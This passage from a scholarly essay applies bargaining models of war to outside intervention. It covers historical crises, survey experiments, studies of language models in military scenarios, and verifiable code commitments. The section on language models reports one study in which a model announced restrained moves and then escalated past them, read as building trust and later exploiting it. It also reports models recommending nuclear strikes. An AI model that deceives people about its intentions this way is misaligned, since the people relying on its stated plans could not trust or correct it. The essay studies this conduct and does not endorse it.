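Researchers can also correct for selection by matching, which means comparing each war that had an intervention with similar wars that did not. Gilligan and Sergenti used matching to study United Nations missions because earlier work had drawn conclusions about kinds of war in which the UN had never intervened. According to Potter and Scott, Gilligan and Sergenti found that UN involvement after a war made peace more likely to last, but involvement during a war did not help end it. As Gilligan and Sergenti acknowledged, matching can account only for differences that researchers have measured, so an unmeasured cause of both war and intervention could still bias the results.

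Selection also distorts estimates of how intervention affects who wins. If C joins whichever side it thinks is ahead, the sides with outside help will win more often even if the help achieves nothing. If C joins only to rescue a favourite that is about to lose, its help will look less effective than it is. Powell warned that his model implies serious selection problems of this sort. To correct for them, a researcher would need to know how the war was going, and how C thought it was going, just before C chose a side.

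## Wars begun on a wrong forecast of who would join

Disputants have to decide whether to fight before they know who else will join. Shirkey notes in *Which Wars Spread?* that only 27 of 99 interventions in wars between states came within the first 30 days. In the other 72 cases, the disputants had to forecast a choice that C might not make for months or years. A wrong forecast can lead to war in two ways, depending on whether A and B share it.

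### Two forecasts that leave no deal

Suppose A puts the chance of intervention at qA and B puts it at qB. A then wants at least p − d·qA − cA, and B will concede at most p − d·qB + cB. No division satisfies both if A's minimum is larger than B's maximum, which happens when

d(qB − qA) > cA + cB.

With the base example's costs and d = 0.4, this is the gap of more than 0.5 mentioned earlier.

| A's estimate | B's estimate | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Is there a deal? |
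|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.62 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.38 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.62 | Yes |

Disagreement about whether C will come is harmful only if B is more confident than A that it will. In the last row, A thinks C is more likely to come than B does, and the bargaining range is more than twice its usual width.

The condition does not depend on the true probability that C will join. When A's and B's estimates differ, at least one of them is wrong, but whether the talks fail does not depend on who is wrong. The condition also limits what disagreement about C can explain. If C's help would lower A's chance of winning by 0.2 or less, a deal exists even if B is certain that C will join and A is certain that it won't.

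A and B can also disagree about how much C's help would affect the outcome of a war. If both put the chance of intervention at 0.8, but A thinks the help would lower its chance of winning by only 0.1 while B thinks 0.4, A again wants at least 0.42 and B again concedes at most 0.38.

### The same mistake on both sides

Suppose A holds 0.4 of the good and both sides are sure that C will stay out, when in fact C would join with probability 0.5. A values a fight at 0.5, though it is really worth 0.3. B shares this mistake and could satisfy A by conceding another 0.1, so a deal is still possible.

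The wrong forecast gives A a reason to make a threat, which carries the 25 percent risk of war found earlier when B alone knows its cost of fighting. With the right forecast, A would have demanded nothing. If A prefers to seize the good by surprise, B has no chance to concede.

A historian who shows that C's entry surprised the attacker therefore still has to find out what the protected side expected. Otherwise, the historian cannot tell a failure of bargaining from an attack that merely looked profitable.

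### How rational sides come to disagree

In *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, Debs (2020) asks how rational enemies could both be optimistic. If a country fights only when it has good news about its prospects, its willingness to fight should worry its opponent.

A private assurance can produce the disagreement, but only if B could also bluff about having one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that C has secretly promised to help B. C would join with probability 0.8 if it has promised and 0.1 if it hasn't. A doesn't know whether C has promised, so it puts q, the probability that C joins, at 0.17 and wants at least 0.43. If B has the promise, it will concede no more than 0.38, so it refuses.

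If B would refuse only when it had a promise, a refusal would reveal the promise. A would raise its estimate to 0.8, and the two could settle. But if half of the Bs without a promise would also refuse, hoping A will think they have one, A raises its estimate only to 0.23. It still wants 0.41, so the two don't reach a deal.

The war of 1859 roughly fits this pattern. Napoleon III had secretly agreed to fight alongside Piedmont, a small Italian kingdom, if Austria appeared to be the aggressor. Austria had grounds to suspect the agreement, so it was only partly secret. Piedmont mobilized, Austria sent an ultimatum and then invaded, and France joined the war. Travlos (2019), in *Mobilization Follies in International Relations*, describes Piedmont as a gambler who knew the game was rigged, although France could still have backed out.

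Bas and Schub (2016), in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*, used secret alliances to test the idea more widely. A state with a secret ally knows something about its own prospects that its adversary does not. They found that conflict was more likely where such secrets gave the two sides reason for greater optimism. Secret alliances are a more direct measure of private information than most studies have. However, states that already expect a war have more reason to sign secret treaties, which could explain part of the link.

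A and B can also disagree about whether C will join when there is no secret treaty. If C keeps its promise vague on purpose, each side has to judge from its own sources what C will do. B's diplomats usually have better access to C's government than A's do, but C may be telling them what it thinks will please them.

### Whom initiators attack

Most wars stay between the two states that began them. Liebel (2012), in *Endogenous Information and Inter-state War Expansion*, counts 26 of 95 wars between 1816 and 2007 that grew to include others. Gartner and Siverson (1996), in *War expansion and war outcome*, argued that this is because initiators choose targets that they expect to get no outside help and that they can beat on their own. If so, initiators should win most often in one-against-one wars and least often when the target gets help. Wars from 1816 to 1975 fitted that prediction.

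Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, found a similar pattern in 79 large wars between 1815 and 1991. Initiators won about 61.5 percent of the wars that no outsider joined after the first day, and 37 percent of the 17 wars that an outsider did join. They won 22 percent of the nine wars in which an outsider joined the target. Initiators at least three times as strong as their targets won 72 percent of their wars when no outsider joined and 25 percent when one did, though the second figure covers only eight wars.

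Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that outsiders who join the target's side are a source of miscalculation. As evidence, they cite Gartner and Siverson's finding that initiators choose targets whose allies they judge unreliable, and the estimate by Leeds and colleagues that allies keep their promises about three quarters of the time. But that estimate is an average over many allies, so an initiator can know that most allies are reliable and still be right that a particular one isn't.

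The nine wars in which someone helped the target do not establish that the initiators miscalculated. If all 79 initiators had correctly estimated an 11 percent chance of such help and attacked anyway, about nine would still have faced it. Distinguishing miscalculation from bad luck requires evidence of what the leaders expected.

### Britain in July 1914

The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped that Britain would stay out of a war between Germany and France. Kaiser Wilhelm II gave weight to a letter from his brother, who reported that King George V had told him on 26 July that Britain would try to remain neutral. The king remembered adding that Britain might be dragged in. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, had been warning Berlin for days, and on 29 July he passed on Grey's statement that Britain might have to act quickly if France became involved.

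Bethmann then pressed Austria-Hungary to accept mediation, which is good evidence that his forecast had mattered to him. But correcting his mistake was not enough to stop the war. The army's leaders had already discounted British help for France, and Germany went to war within days, after Russia had ordered general mobilization.

France was also unsure whether Britain would fight. On 1 August 1914 its ambassador in London, Paul Cambon, still could not get a promise of help, and the British cabinet had not decided. The cabinet moved towards war over the next two days, as Germany demanded passage through Belgium. France and Germany may therefore have disagreed little about what Britain would do, and for most of the crisis Britain had no settled policy for either of them to discover.

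Debs notes that French and German leaders both celebrated Russia's mobilization, although it was certain to set off a European war. Rival forecasts of British entry are unlikely to have been the main reason for this apparent optimism, given the uncertainty in London. Historians disagree about how much error contributed to the war. As Lindley and Schildkraut summarize the debate, Fritz Fischer blamed deliberate German policy, others blamed a web of misperceptions, and Jack Levy argued that several powers wanted a war, but a much smaller one.

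### Two forecasts in Korea

Before the North Korean attack of June 1950, Kim Il Sung assured Stalin that it would succeed within days, before the Americans could react. Stalin was less confident and would not commit Soviet troops.

They had public evidence for their forecast besides the American withdrawal. In January 1950 the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left South Korea out of the "defensive perimeter" he described in a speech. Critics have blamed the speech for the war ever since. But Acheson also said that countries outside the line could look to the United Nations if attacked, and the Communist victory in China is a more prominent factor in the Soviet documents than anything he said.

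American planners had rated Korea as strategically unimportant, and President Truman decided to fight only after the invasion. Even someone who had read every American war plan might therefore have expected the United States to stay out, as Kim did. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, had asked for a guarantee and failed to get one. Since neither side could count on American help for the South, this looks more like a shared mistake than a disagreement about whether the Americans would fight. The North wanted the whole country and did not offer terms that a better forecast might have improved.

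By October, American and South Korean troops were advancing into the North, and China was now the outsider that might come to the North's aid. Early on 3 October, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Liebel recounts a public declaration a week later. American officials distrusted Panikkar as a messenger and took the warning for a bluff. On 12 October the CIA judged full-scale Chinese intervention possible but not probable that year.

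On 15 October 1950, General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces in Korea, told Truman that there was very little chance China would intervene. He said that China could get no more than 50,000 or 60,000 men across the Yalu River, and that they would be slaughtered. By late November about 300,000 Chinese troops were in Korea. MacArthur had misjudged both the probability that China would join the war (q) and the difference it would make if it did (d).

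It is harder to say what a better-informed observer would have concluded on 3 October. A message from Mao to Stalin dated 2 October survives in two versions. In the Chinese version Mao says he will send troops, and in the Russian one he says that for now he won't. Historians generally think he never sent the Chinese version. China made its final decision to send troops later that month, then moved its army secretly at night. Secrecy helped it win the first battles, but a visible army on the border might have stopped the advance.

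Some historians think halting at the 38th parallel would have kept China out of the Korean War. Others, citing Mao's wider revolutionary aims, think he would probably have fought anyway. If the second group is right, the mistaken American forecast affected the course of the war more than China's decision to join it.

### Kuwait in 1961 and 1990

Six days after Kuwait became independent in June 1961, Iraq's ruler, Abd al-Karim Qasim, claimed it as Iraqi territory. Britain had just promised to help Kuwait if asked. British troops began landing on 1 July, several thousand arrived within days, and Iraq did not invade.

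No outside country sent troops to Kuwait before Iraq invaded in 1990. On 25 July the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that her government took no position on Iraq's border dispute with Kuwait. According to her report of the meeting, she also asked about the Iraqi troops on the border and urged a peaceful settlement. Other American officials said publicly that the United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait. Iraq invaded on 2 August, and the following January an American-led coalition went to war to expel it.

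The comparison suggests that Iraq would have held back in 1990 if it had seen foreign troops arrive, but the inference is weak. There is little evidence that Qasim was preparing to invade, and some historians suspect that Britain exaggerated the danger. Iraq in 1990 also had a far larger army and heavy debts from its war with Iran, so it may have been harder to deter.

It is also not clear that Saddam thought the Americans would do nothing. According to the Iraqi record of the July meeting, he told Glaspie that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. He had therefore at least imagined fighting the United States, and may have been wrong mainly about how much it would do. Lindley and Schildkraut cite Janice Gross Stein's view that he stayed in Kuwait because he believed, without good grounds, in an American conspiracy to destroy him. Such a belief would weaken any threat, because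 if A thinks C will attack whatever A does, a high q gives A no reason to hold back.

### Georgia and Ukraine

In one reading of the August 2008 war between Georgia and Russia, Russia was the challenger, Georgia was the protected side and the United States was the possible intervener. American instructors had trained Georgian troops, and in April NATO had declared that Georgia would one day become a member. Erosi Kitsmarishvili, a former Georgian ambassador to Moscow, later testified that leaders in Tbilisi believed they had American backing for an operation. The Georgian government denied this, and American officials said they had privately warned against using force.

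The other reading starts from a European Union inquiry led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, which found that open war began, after long provocation, with a Georgian attack on Tskhinvali, the capital of the breakaway region of South Ossetia. On this reading, Georgia was the challenger, South Ossetia the protected side and Russia the intervener, and Georgia underestimated how likely Russia was to intervene. Georgia maintained that Russian forces were already on their way in. On either reading, Russia correctly predicted that the United States would not fight. The United States flew Georgian soldiers home from Iraq and sent aid.

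Russia was also right in 2022 that no Western army would defend Ukraine, since President Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight there. It was wrong about other kinds of help. Suppose A sees a 2 percent chance that outsiders will send troops, which would lower its probability of winning by 0.5, and a 90 percent chance that they will send weapons, which it thinks would lower that probability by 0.05. If A would win without outside intervention with probability p = 0.6, and fighting has a cost of 0.1, a fight looks worth 0.445. If the weapons in fact lower its probability of winning by 0.3, the fight is worth 0.22, even though A was right about how likely troops and weapons were.

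Russian leaders had reason to expect little from Western aid to Ukraine. The Western response to the seizure of Crimea had been mild, and captured plans show that they meant to overrun Ukraine in about ten days, too quickly for aid deliveries to make a difference. Many Western officials also expected Kyiv to fall quickly. The scale of later aid depended on Ukraine surviving the first weeks, so Russia underestimated outside support largely because it underestimated the Ukrainians. Whether a correct forecast would have produced a settlement is disputed, because Moscow's demands in December 2021 went well beyond what Ukraine alone could concede.

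If two sides disagree only about whether C will join, they should be able to settle once C has joined or plainly stayed out. Georgia agreed to a ceasefire within days. But fighting continued for four years after Britain entered the First World War in 1914, and for more than two and a half years after China entered the Korean War. Something besides the original forecast must have kept those wars going.

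### Mobilizing to bring an outsider in

Sometimes the weaker state openly gambles on intervention, a strategy Travlos calls "compellence via proxy". It calls up its army against the stronger state, expecting the great powers to fear a war and force its opponent to make concessions. If they don't, the weaker state has paid for a mobilization and stirred up its own hardliners, and its government may find backing down as dangerous as defeat.

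He examined six mobilizations by Greece and Serbia between 1878 and 1909.

| Mobilization | Result |
|---|---|
| Greece, 1878 | Great powers made it back down |
| Greece, 1880–81 | Gained Thessaly from the Ottoman Empire without war |
| Serbia, 1885 | War with Bulgaria, and defeat |
| Greece, 1885 | Great powers blockaded Greece |
| Greece, 1897 | War with the Ottoman Empire, and defeat |
| Serbia, 1908–09 | Backed down without gains |

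The one success came when Greece demanded land that the great powers had already awarded it. In the other cases, at least some of the powers opposed the demand. This suggests forecasting what C will do by asking first what it wants from the dispute, and then how much a war would alarm it.

Travlos also asked why some governments retreat when the gamble fails. He expected retreat to be hardest for governments that depend on a medium-sized group of supporters, because such a group is large enough to be dangerous and small enough to organise. A wider set of 68 mobilizations did not support this. The set is rough and was compiled for a paper meant to teach students about research. States' motives are inferred from how long they stayed mobilized, and the set includes the United States before it entered the Second World War, which Travlos admits is a poor fit.

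### What a list of wars leaves out

Five of the six Balkan gambles failed, but only two of those failures, Serbia's in 1885 and Greece's in 1897, ended in war. A historian who studied only wars would find a misplaced hope of rescue behind both, but would miss three other governments that may have made the same mistake and then backed down. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why historians also need to count the cases that ended peacefully.

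Studying only wars also makes challengers look more reckless than they are. Suppose C would join with probability 0.5 in every dispute, and half of all challengers estimate this probability at 0.2 while the other half estimate it at 0.8. Their estimates are right on average. If each challenger holds 0.4 of the good and B offers nothing more, a challenger will attack only if its estimate is below 0.25. All the attacks then come from challengers who underestimated the chance that C would join, and historians rarely study those who overestimated it and did not attack.

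Hindsight also makes these forecasts harder to judge. Once C has joined, its earlier warnings stand out from the reassuring signals, and a forecast that gave it a 20 percent chance of joining looks foolish even if it was sound. The documents can show that Bethmann hoped for British neutrality and that MacArthur dismissed the threat of Chinese intervention. But to learn how much such errors raise the risk of war, researchers would have to look for them just as carefully in crises that ended peacefully.

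## Experiments with people and with language models

The historical record is hard to interpret because the states in the most danger have the most reason to sign a defence pact. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning pacts at random.

In the earlier example of 1,000 states, pacts seemed to nearly triple the risk of a dispute, although each pact cut that risk by a quarter. If a lottery had given pacts to half of the endangered states and half of the others, the yearly rates would have been 0.64 percent with a pact and 0.85 percent without. Comparing these rates would have shown the true reduction.

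Researchers cannot randomly assign real alliances, so they vary descriptions of them. Participants read about an imaginary attack, and researchers randomly assign whether the victim in each participant's version is an ally. If the two groups are large, any clear difference between their answers comes from that change in the text.

But the participants will not have to fight, pay for a war or face voters afterwards. They also read in one line what a government would have to piece together from conflicting reports. Such an experiment can show that a treaty changes what people say they would support, but not that it would bring an army to B's defence.

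### Public support for defending an ally

Public opinion can affect *a*, the term in C's decision rule for what C loses by breaking its word. If a treaty makes voters more willing to defend B, a government that stays out will disappoint more of them.

In *Military Alliances and Public Support for War*, Tomz and Weeks (2021) used experiments to show that an alliance greatly increased Americans' support for defending a victim of aggression. Respondents worried more about their country's reputation and felt a stronger moral duty to help when the victim was an ally. The alliance raised support most when intervention would be costly, the stakes were low and the victim was not a democracy.

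The decision rule implies something similar, because a penalty for staying out doesn't change C's decision if C would fight anyway. A simpler explanation is that support has less room to rise when it is already high.

Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondrej Rosendorf ran a similar experiment with representative samples in six countries, which Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes. Respondents read about the invasion of an unnamed country and rated, on a five-point scale, their support for sending their own military to stop it. The researchers independently varied four features of the story:

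- whether the victim had an alliance with the respondent's country
- whether it was a democracy
- whether the respondent's country had high security and economic stakes in the conflict
- whether intervening would be costly

The experiment had 16 versions. Varying democracy separately matters because people may otherwise assume that an ally is a democracy, and the effect of that assumption would look like an effect of the treaty.

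An alliance had the largest effect on support in the United Kingdom, followed by the United States, Russia and China. It had the smallest effects in India and Brazil. The researchers suggest that recent changes in the American approach to NATO and the greater prominence of Russia and China in world politics may explain some of these differences.

This ranking measures how much a treaty changes support for war, but a challenger needs to know the total level of support. If a treaty raises support from 30 to 55 percent in one country and from 60 to 65 percent in another, it has a larger effect in the first country, but the second is still more willing to fight.

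In the survey, Russians were especially reluctant to defend the victim under any condition, while Chinese and Indian respondents were relatively willing even when the victim was not an ally. Governments also differ in how much they must heed the public, so the same change in opinion could raise a by different amounts.

Everyone in these surveys answered as a citizen of C. The researchers varied the treaty, which is one reason to expect help, but no respondent had to decide what to demand or concede as A or B. The results are therefore evidence about whether C would help, and only indirect evidence about whether A and B expect it to.

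Survey experiments can also test the tripwire argument by telling some respondents that an attack on an ally killed soldiers from their own country, and telling others about the same attack without those deaths. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward have tested the argument on the American public. Such surveys have given mixed results, which fits Reiter and Poast's doubts about tripwires but matters less to Altman's case for them, which does not depend on voters' anger.

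### Four studies of language models

Language models are AI systems trained to produce text, and many AI agents run on them. Researchers can give a model the same kind of scenario they give survey respondents and repeat it hundreds of times.

Four recent studies tested language models on decisions about military force. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) asked models whether they would order a military intervention. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had them play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked them to advise real states in invented situations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a question changed the models' advice.

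| Study | Models | Size | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | GPT-4o-mini, and four others on one scenario | 64,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini | The model is itself the possible intervener |
| Payne | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | In one scenario, allies watch but never join |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight American and Chinese models | 380,560 answers | The scenarios leave out present-day alliances |
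| Touchent | Nine models from six companies | 30 runs in each of 108 conditions | None |

None of the four studies varied q, the likelihood that an outsider would help a disputant, so none tested its effect on bargaining. They are more useful as evidence of how a model might act as C and how well anyone could predict its actions. The results may not hold for the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since those in the table.

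### A model deciding whether to intervene

Chupilkin's experiment most closely resembles C's decision. The model played the leader of a nuclear-armed power considering one of five operations: a preemptive war, an air campaign to protect civilians, an invasion to keep a neighbour in its sphere of influence, the conquest of a breakaway island, or the defence of a partner against invasion.

Chupilkin gave each scenario seven facts, each with two possible values. For example, the chance of a quick victory was either at least 70 percent or at most 30 percent, and domestic support was either 65 or 25 percent. The model received every combination 100 times and answered on a scale from 0 (definitely not invading) to 100 (definitely invading).

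| Fact in the prompt | Effect on the score, all scenarios | Effect on the score, defence of a partner |
|---|---|---|
| High domestic support | +25.6 | +29.6 |
| High chance of victory | +22.9 | +23.8 |
| Universal international condemnation | −8.9 | −6.9 |
| Heavy military casualties | −7.6 | −10.6 |
| Severe economic shock | −6.5 | −7.5 |
| Heavy civilian casualties | −5.7 | −8.6 |
| Closing window of opportunity | +1.1 | +2.8 |

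The two largest effects fit the decision rule reasonably well, since a better chance of victory makes C's help more useful and domestic support makes fighting less damaging for a leader. They also reinforced each other, with a high chance of victory adding 31 points when domestic support was high but only 15 when it was low. Chupilkin suggests that low support already pushes the score towards zero, so the other facts have little effect.

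The average score was highest for defending a partner, at 43.4, compared with 30.4 to 35.5 for the other operations. This does not show that a commitment made the model more willing to fight, because every version of the partner scenario included defence commitments in the region and a formal request for help. The scenario also differed from the others in its enemy, its military plan and the urgency of the threat.

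The wording also makes the scores hard to interpret. Every scenario ended by asking whether to order an invasion of "Country B", but in this scenario Country B was the partner. A high score could mean agreeing to land reinforcements there, and a low score could mean refusing to invade a partner.

Chupilkin gave four other models only the sphere-of-influence scenario. Their average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A high chance of victory lowered Sonnet's score by 7.7 points, while a closing window of opportunity raised it by 19.3.

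Chupilkin calls the results "remarkably consistent" across models because domestic support and the chance of victory mattered for most of them. But the differences would matter at least as much to a challenger trying to predict what C would do, because a forecast based on GPT-4o would be badly wrong if C relied on Sonnet.

### Rivals in a nuclear crisis

In Payne's games, two models led hostile nuclear powers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

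One scenario made alliance credibility the main stake. Payne's prompt described three allies who would reconsider their security commitments if the leader backed down, and four regional partners who might defect to the rival. These threats penalize backing down, much as the term *a* does in the decision rule. But the allies never joined the fighting, and Payne did not run the same scenario without them.

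Payne reports three games of this scenario. Claude and Gemini escalated within 16 turns to a threat against major cities. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear attack on a military base and ended after 19 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. Behaviour differed greatly between the games despite the same pressure from allies, but each pairing played only once, so chance could explain some of the difference.

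The models often acted differently from what they had announced. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at the lower levels of escalation. It went further than announced 70 percent of the time at middle levels and 60 percent at high levels. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. If C behaved like this, its record in minor disputes would not show whether it would keep its word in a major one.

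The games are a weaker test of whether threats deter. Payne reports that each side saw the other's announcement only after both had acted, so an announcement could affect the rival's choices only on later turns, through the announcing side's reputation.

The forecasts are also hard to judge because the steps on Payne's escalation scale are uneven. A diplomatic protest scores 3, all-out conventional war 100 and strategic nuclear war 1,000. Claude's predictions were wrong by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. An error of 85 points could be the difference between a protest and a full-scale assault, or less than the gap between two kinds of nuclear threat.

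The direction of the errors is easier to interpret. GPT-5.2 tended to expect less aggression than it met, while Gemini expected more.

The most serious errors came in games with deadlines. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight that had one. In one game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A challenger who judges C by its past restraint could make the same mistake if C's situation has changed. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

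Payne also found that no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The rules gave them little reason to, because territory moved towards whichever side escalated further and no game could end in an agreed division. In the bargaining model, a concession can secure peace, but in these games it mostly meant losing territory. The result is therefore poor evidence that models would refuse a deal inside a bargaining range. Payne lists alliances and extended deterrence among the subjects for future work.

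### Predicting a model's choice

Jensen and colleagues left present-day alliances out of their 151 scenarios so they could put different states into the same situation. Models chose from a fixed list of actions that did not include consulting allies.

A model's answers could still reflect real alliances, because it had learned about the state it was advising. In one published answer, the Chinese model ERNIE advised Japan against building nuclear weapons partly because the United States already protected it, although the question had not mentioned the United States.

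The models recommended building nuclear weapons in 0.2 percent of answers for Japan, which has an American guarantee. For two states without one, they did so in 5 percent of answers for Iran and none for South Africa. Overall, every model recommended against building them in about 99 percent of its answers or more, and the differences between states were not statistically significant, so these results do not show that expected protection changed the advice. A proper test would describe the same unnamed state each time and give it a protector in only half of the prompts.

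Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. In crises where the model had to decide how far to escalate, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The rate of such mixed answers ranged from 13 percent for Gemini to 42 percent for DeepSeek.

If C left its decision to a model this variable, even someone who knew everything about C could give only a probability that C would join. Repeated trials could help A and B estimate that probability, but five are too few. If three of five runs produced a decision to join, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.15 to 0.95. With 60 of 100 runs, the range would narrow to between 0.5 and 0.7.

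Even that estimate would apply only to one wording of the question. In Touchent's experiment, models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a contest with an enemy that could not retaliate. When the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it did so in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 also recommended launching less often in Japanese when its side was winning, but in French its launch rate rose from 53 to 100 percent. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs regardless of language.

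To find out what caused the change, Touchent gave Sonnet an English prompt and told it which language to reason in. Sonnet recommended launching in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. This fits Touchent's view that the language of the reasoning matters more than the language of the question. But the instruction itself had a large effect, since Sonnet had recommended launching in only 40 percent of the English runs without it.

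Deciding to launch is different from deciding to help an ally, but suppose a model acting for C were equally sensitive to the language it reasoned in. If B tested the model while it reasoned in English and A tested it while it reasoned in Japanese, B would estimate q at 0.93 and A at 0.37. With the base example's costs and d = 0.4, no deal is possible when B's estimate exceeds A's by more than 0.5. The gap here is 0.56, so the two sides could not reach a deal even though both had tested the same model honestly.

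### Varying the chance of help

None of these four studies gave people and models the same task, so their results cannot be compared directly. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf asked people about their support for sending troops, while Chupilkin asked a model acting as a leader whether to invade. GPT-4o-mini's decisions depended more on costs when domestic support was high. Chupilkin contrasts this with the usual view of human leaders, but had no human answers to the same prompts.

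Jensen and colleagues cite one matched comparison, in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) put national-security experts and language models through the same US–China wargame. The models, which are even older, could respond more aggressively than the experts, and their responses shifted with changes to the scenario.

The same laboratory game could test the bargaining model on people and language models. Two players divide $10. If they fight, A pays $1 and B pays an amount between $0 and $2 that only B knows. A then has a 60 percent chance of winning the full $10. In half of the games, both players also know that a third player has a 50 percent chance of joining, which would lower A's chance of winning to 20 percent.

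The model predicts that A will demand $6.50 without the third player and $4.50 with it, and that B will refuse a quarter of the time in both cases. People may not behave that way, because an even split is a natural place to settle. If A would not ask for less than $5, B would refuse half the time, so expected help would double the risk of a fight even though both players knew the odds.

The experimenter could also give the players different information. With both costs fixed at $1, suppose A is told that help for B has a 20 percent chance of arriving, while B is told the chance is 80 percent. A should then insist on at least $4.20, and B should concede at most $3.80. If most pairs settled anyway, conflicting forecasts would do less harm than the model predicts.

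Detecting a small effect on the risk of a fight would take many games. A researcher would need a little over 200 games in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a refusal rate of 25 percent from one of 37.5 percent. Language models can play that many cheaply, but 200 games with one model are more like 200 games with one person than with 200 different people. A researcher would have to repeat the experiment with many models before drawing conclusions about AI agents in general.

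## AI systems that could prove a commitment to defend others

Testing a model many times gives A and B an estimate of q, the chance that it would intervene. If an ordinary computer program made the decision, they could read the code and work out what it would do. They cannot inspect any government's decision this way. In July 1914, for example, the British cabinet itself had not yet decided whether to fight. A program fixes the decision in advance, and if nobody can alter or stop it, C's preferences once fighting starts no longer affect whether C intervenes.

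Language models lack this transparency. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a neural network consists of millions of numbers that other agents cannot interpret. An AI agent acting as C would therefore need to let conventional code decide whether to intervene and control the resources for doing so, such as money or computing power.

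### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other programs' code and then chooses the player's action. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the solution concept for these games, program equilibrium, in 2004. Programs are in equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs.

The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who choose their own actions both defect.

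Suppose instead that both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The programs match, so both players get 3. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets only 1, because the programs no longer match and the other one defects too. Cooperation is now an equilibrium, but a fragile one, since renaming a single variable in one program would make both defect.

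Kalai and co-authors (2010) studied commitments that depend on what the other players commit to. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that such commitments can also make cooperation stable, and that players remain free not to commit.

Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell (2022) analysed a program that can cooperate with opponents whose code differs from its own. In simplified form, it works like this:

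```
Given the opponent's code:
    search every proof of up to k symbols for a proof
        that the opponent will cooperate with this program
    if there is one, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

When this program meets a copy of itself, each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, removes this circularity. It states that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, then the system can prove S.

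If the statement that both programs cooperate had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. Critch and co-authors showed that this works even when the programs can search only proofs of limited length, as long as the limit k is large enough. Nobody can trick such a program into cooperating with a defector, because the proof system proves only true statements.

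Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

### A program that defends B

Duclaux and colleagues and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner consider only two players. The three-party case here is an application of the bargaining model to their idea, and not one of their results. Suppose C publishes this program:

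```
if A has attacked B
   and B had not demanded more than it held:
       act against A
otherwise:
       do nothing
```

We can leave out the second condition for now. With p = 0.6, d = 0.4 and costs of 0.1 for each side, a fight that A starts is worth 0.1 to A and 0.7 to B if intervention is certain. The bargaining range for A's share therefore moves to 0.1–0.3 again.

If A and B both trust the program, they agree that q = 1, so differing forecasts of q can no longer rule out a deal. But a smaller disagreement about d, the effect of C's help, is now enough to rule one out. A and B can differ about d by up to 0.4 and still have a deal available if q is 0.5, but by only 0.2 if q is 1.

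A program that nobody can change can also make C's help depend on who attacked. In Trager's model, C could not credibly promise this.

| What C's program does | A attacks if its share is below | B attacks if A's share is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Joins any fight on B's side | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Joins only if A attacks first | 0.1 | 0.7 |

B can exploit the last program by provoking A, even though neither side would attack as long as A has between 0.1 and 0.7. Suppose A has 0.4, and B can cut off A's access to shared servers without doing anything that the program counts as an attack. A must then accept the loss or start a fight worth only 0.1 to A, so B can take another 0.3 of the good this way. If A fights back, B gets 0.7 from the fight, which is more than its original share of 0.6.

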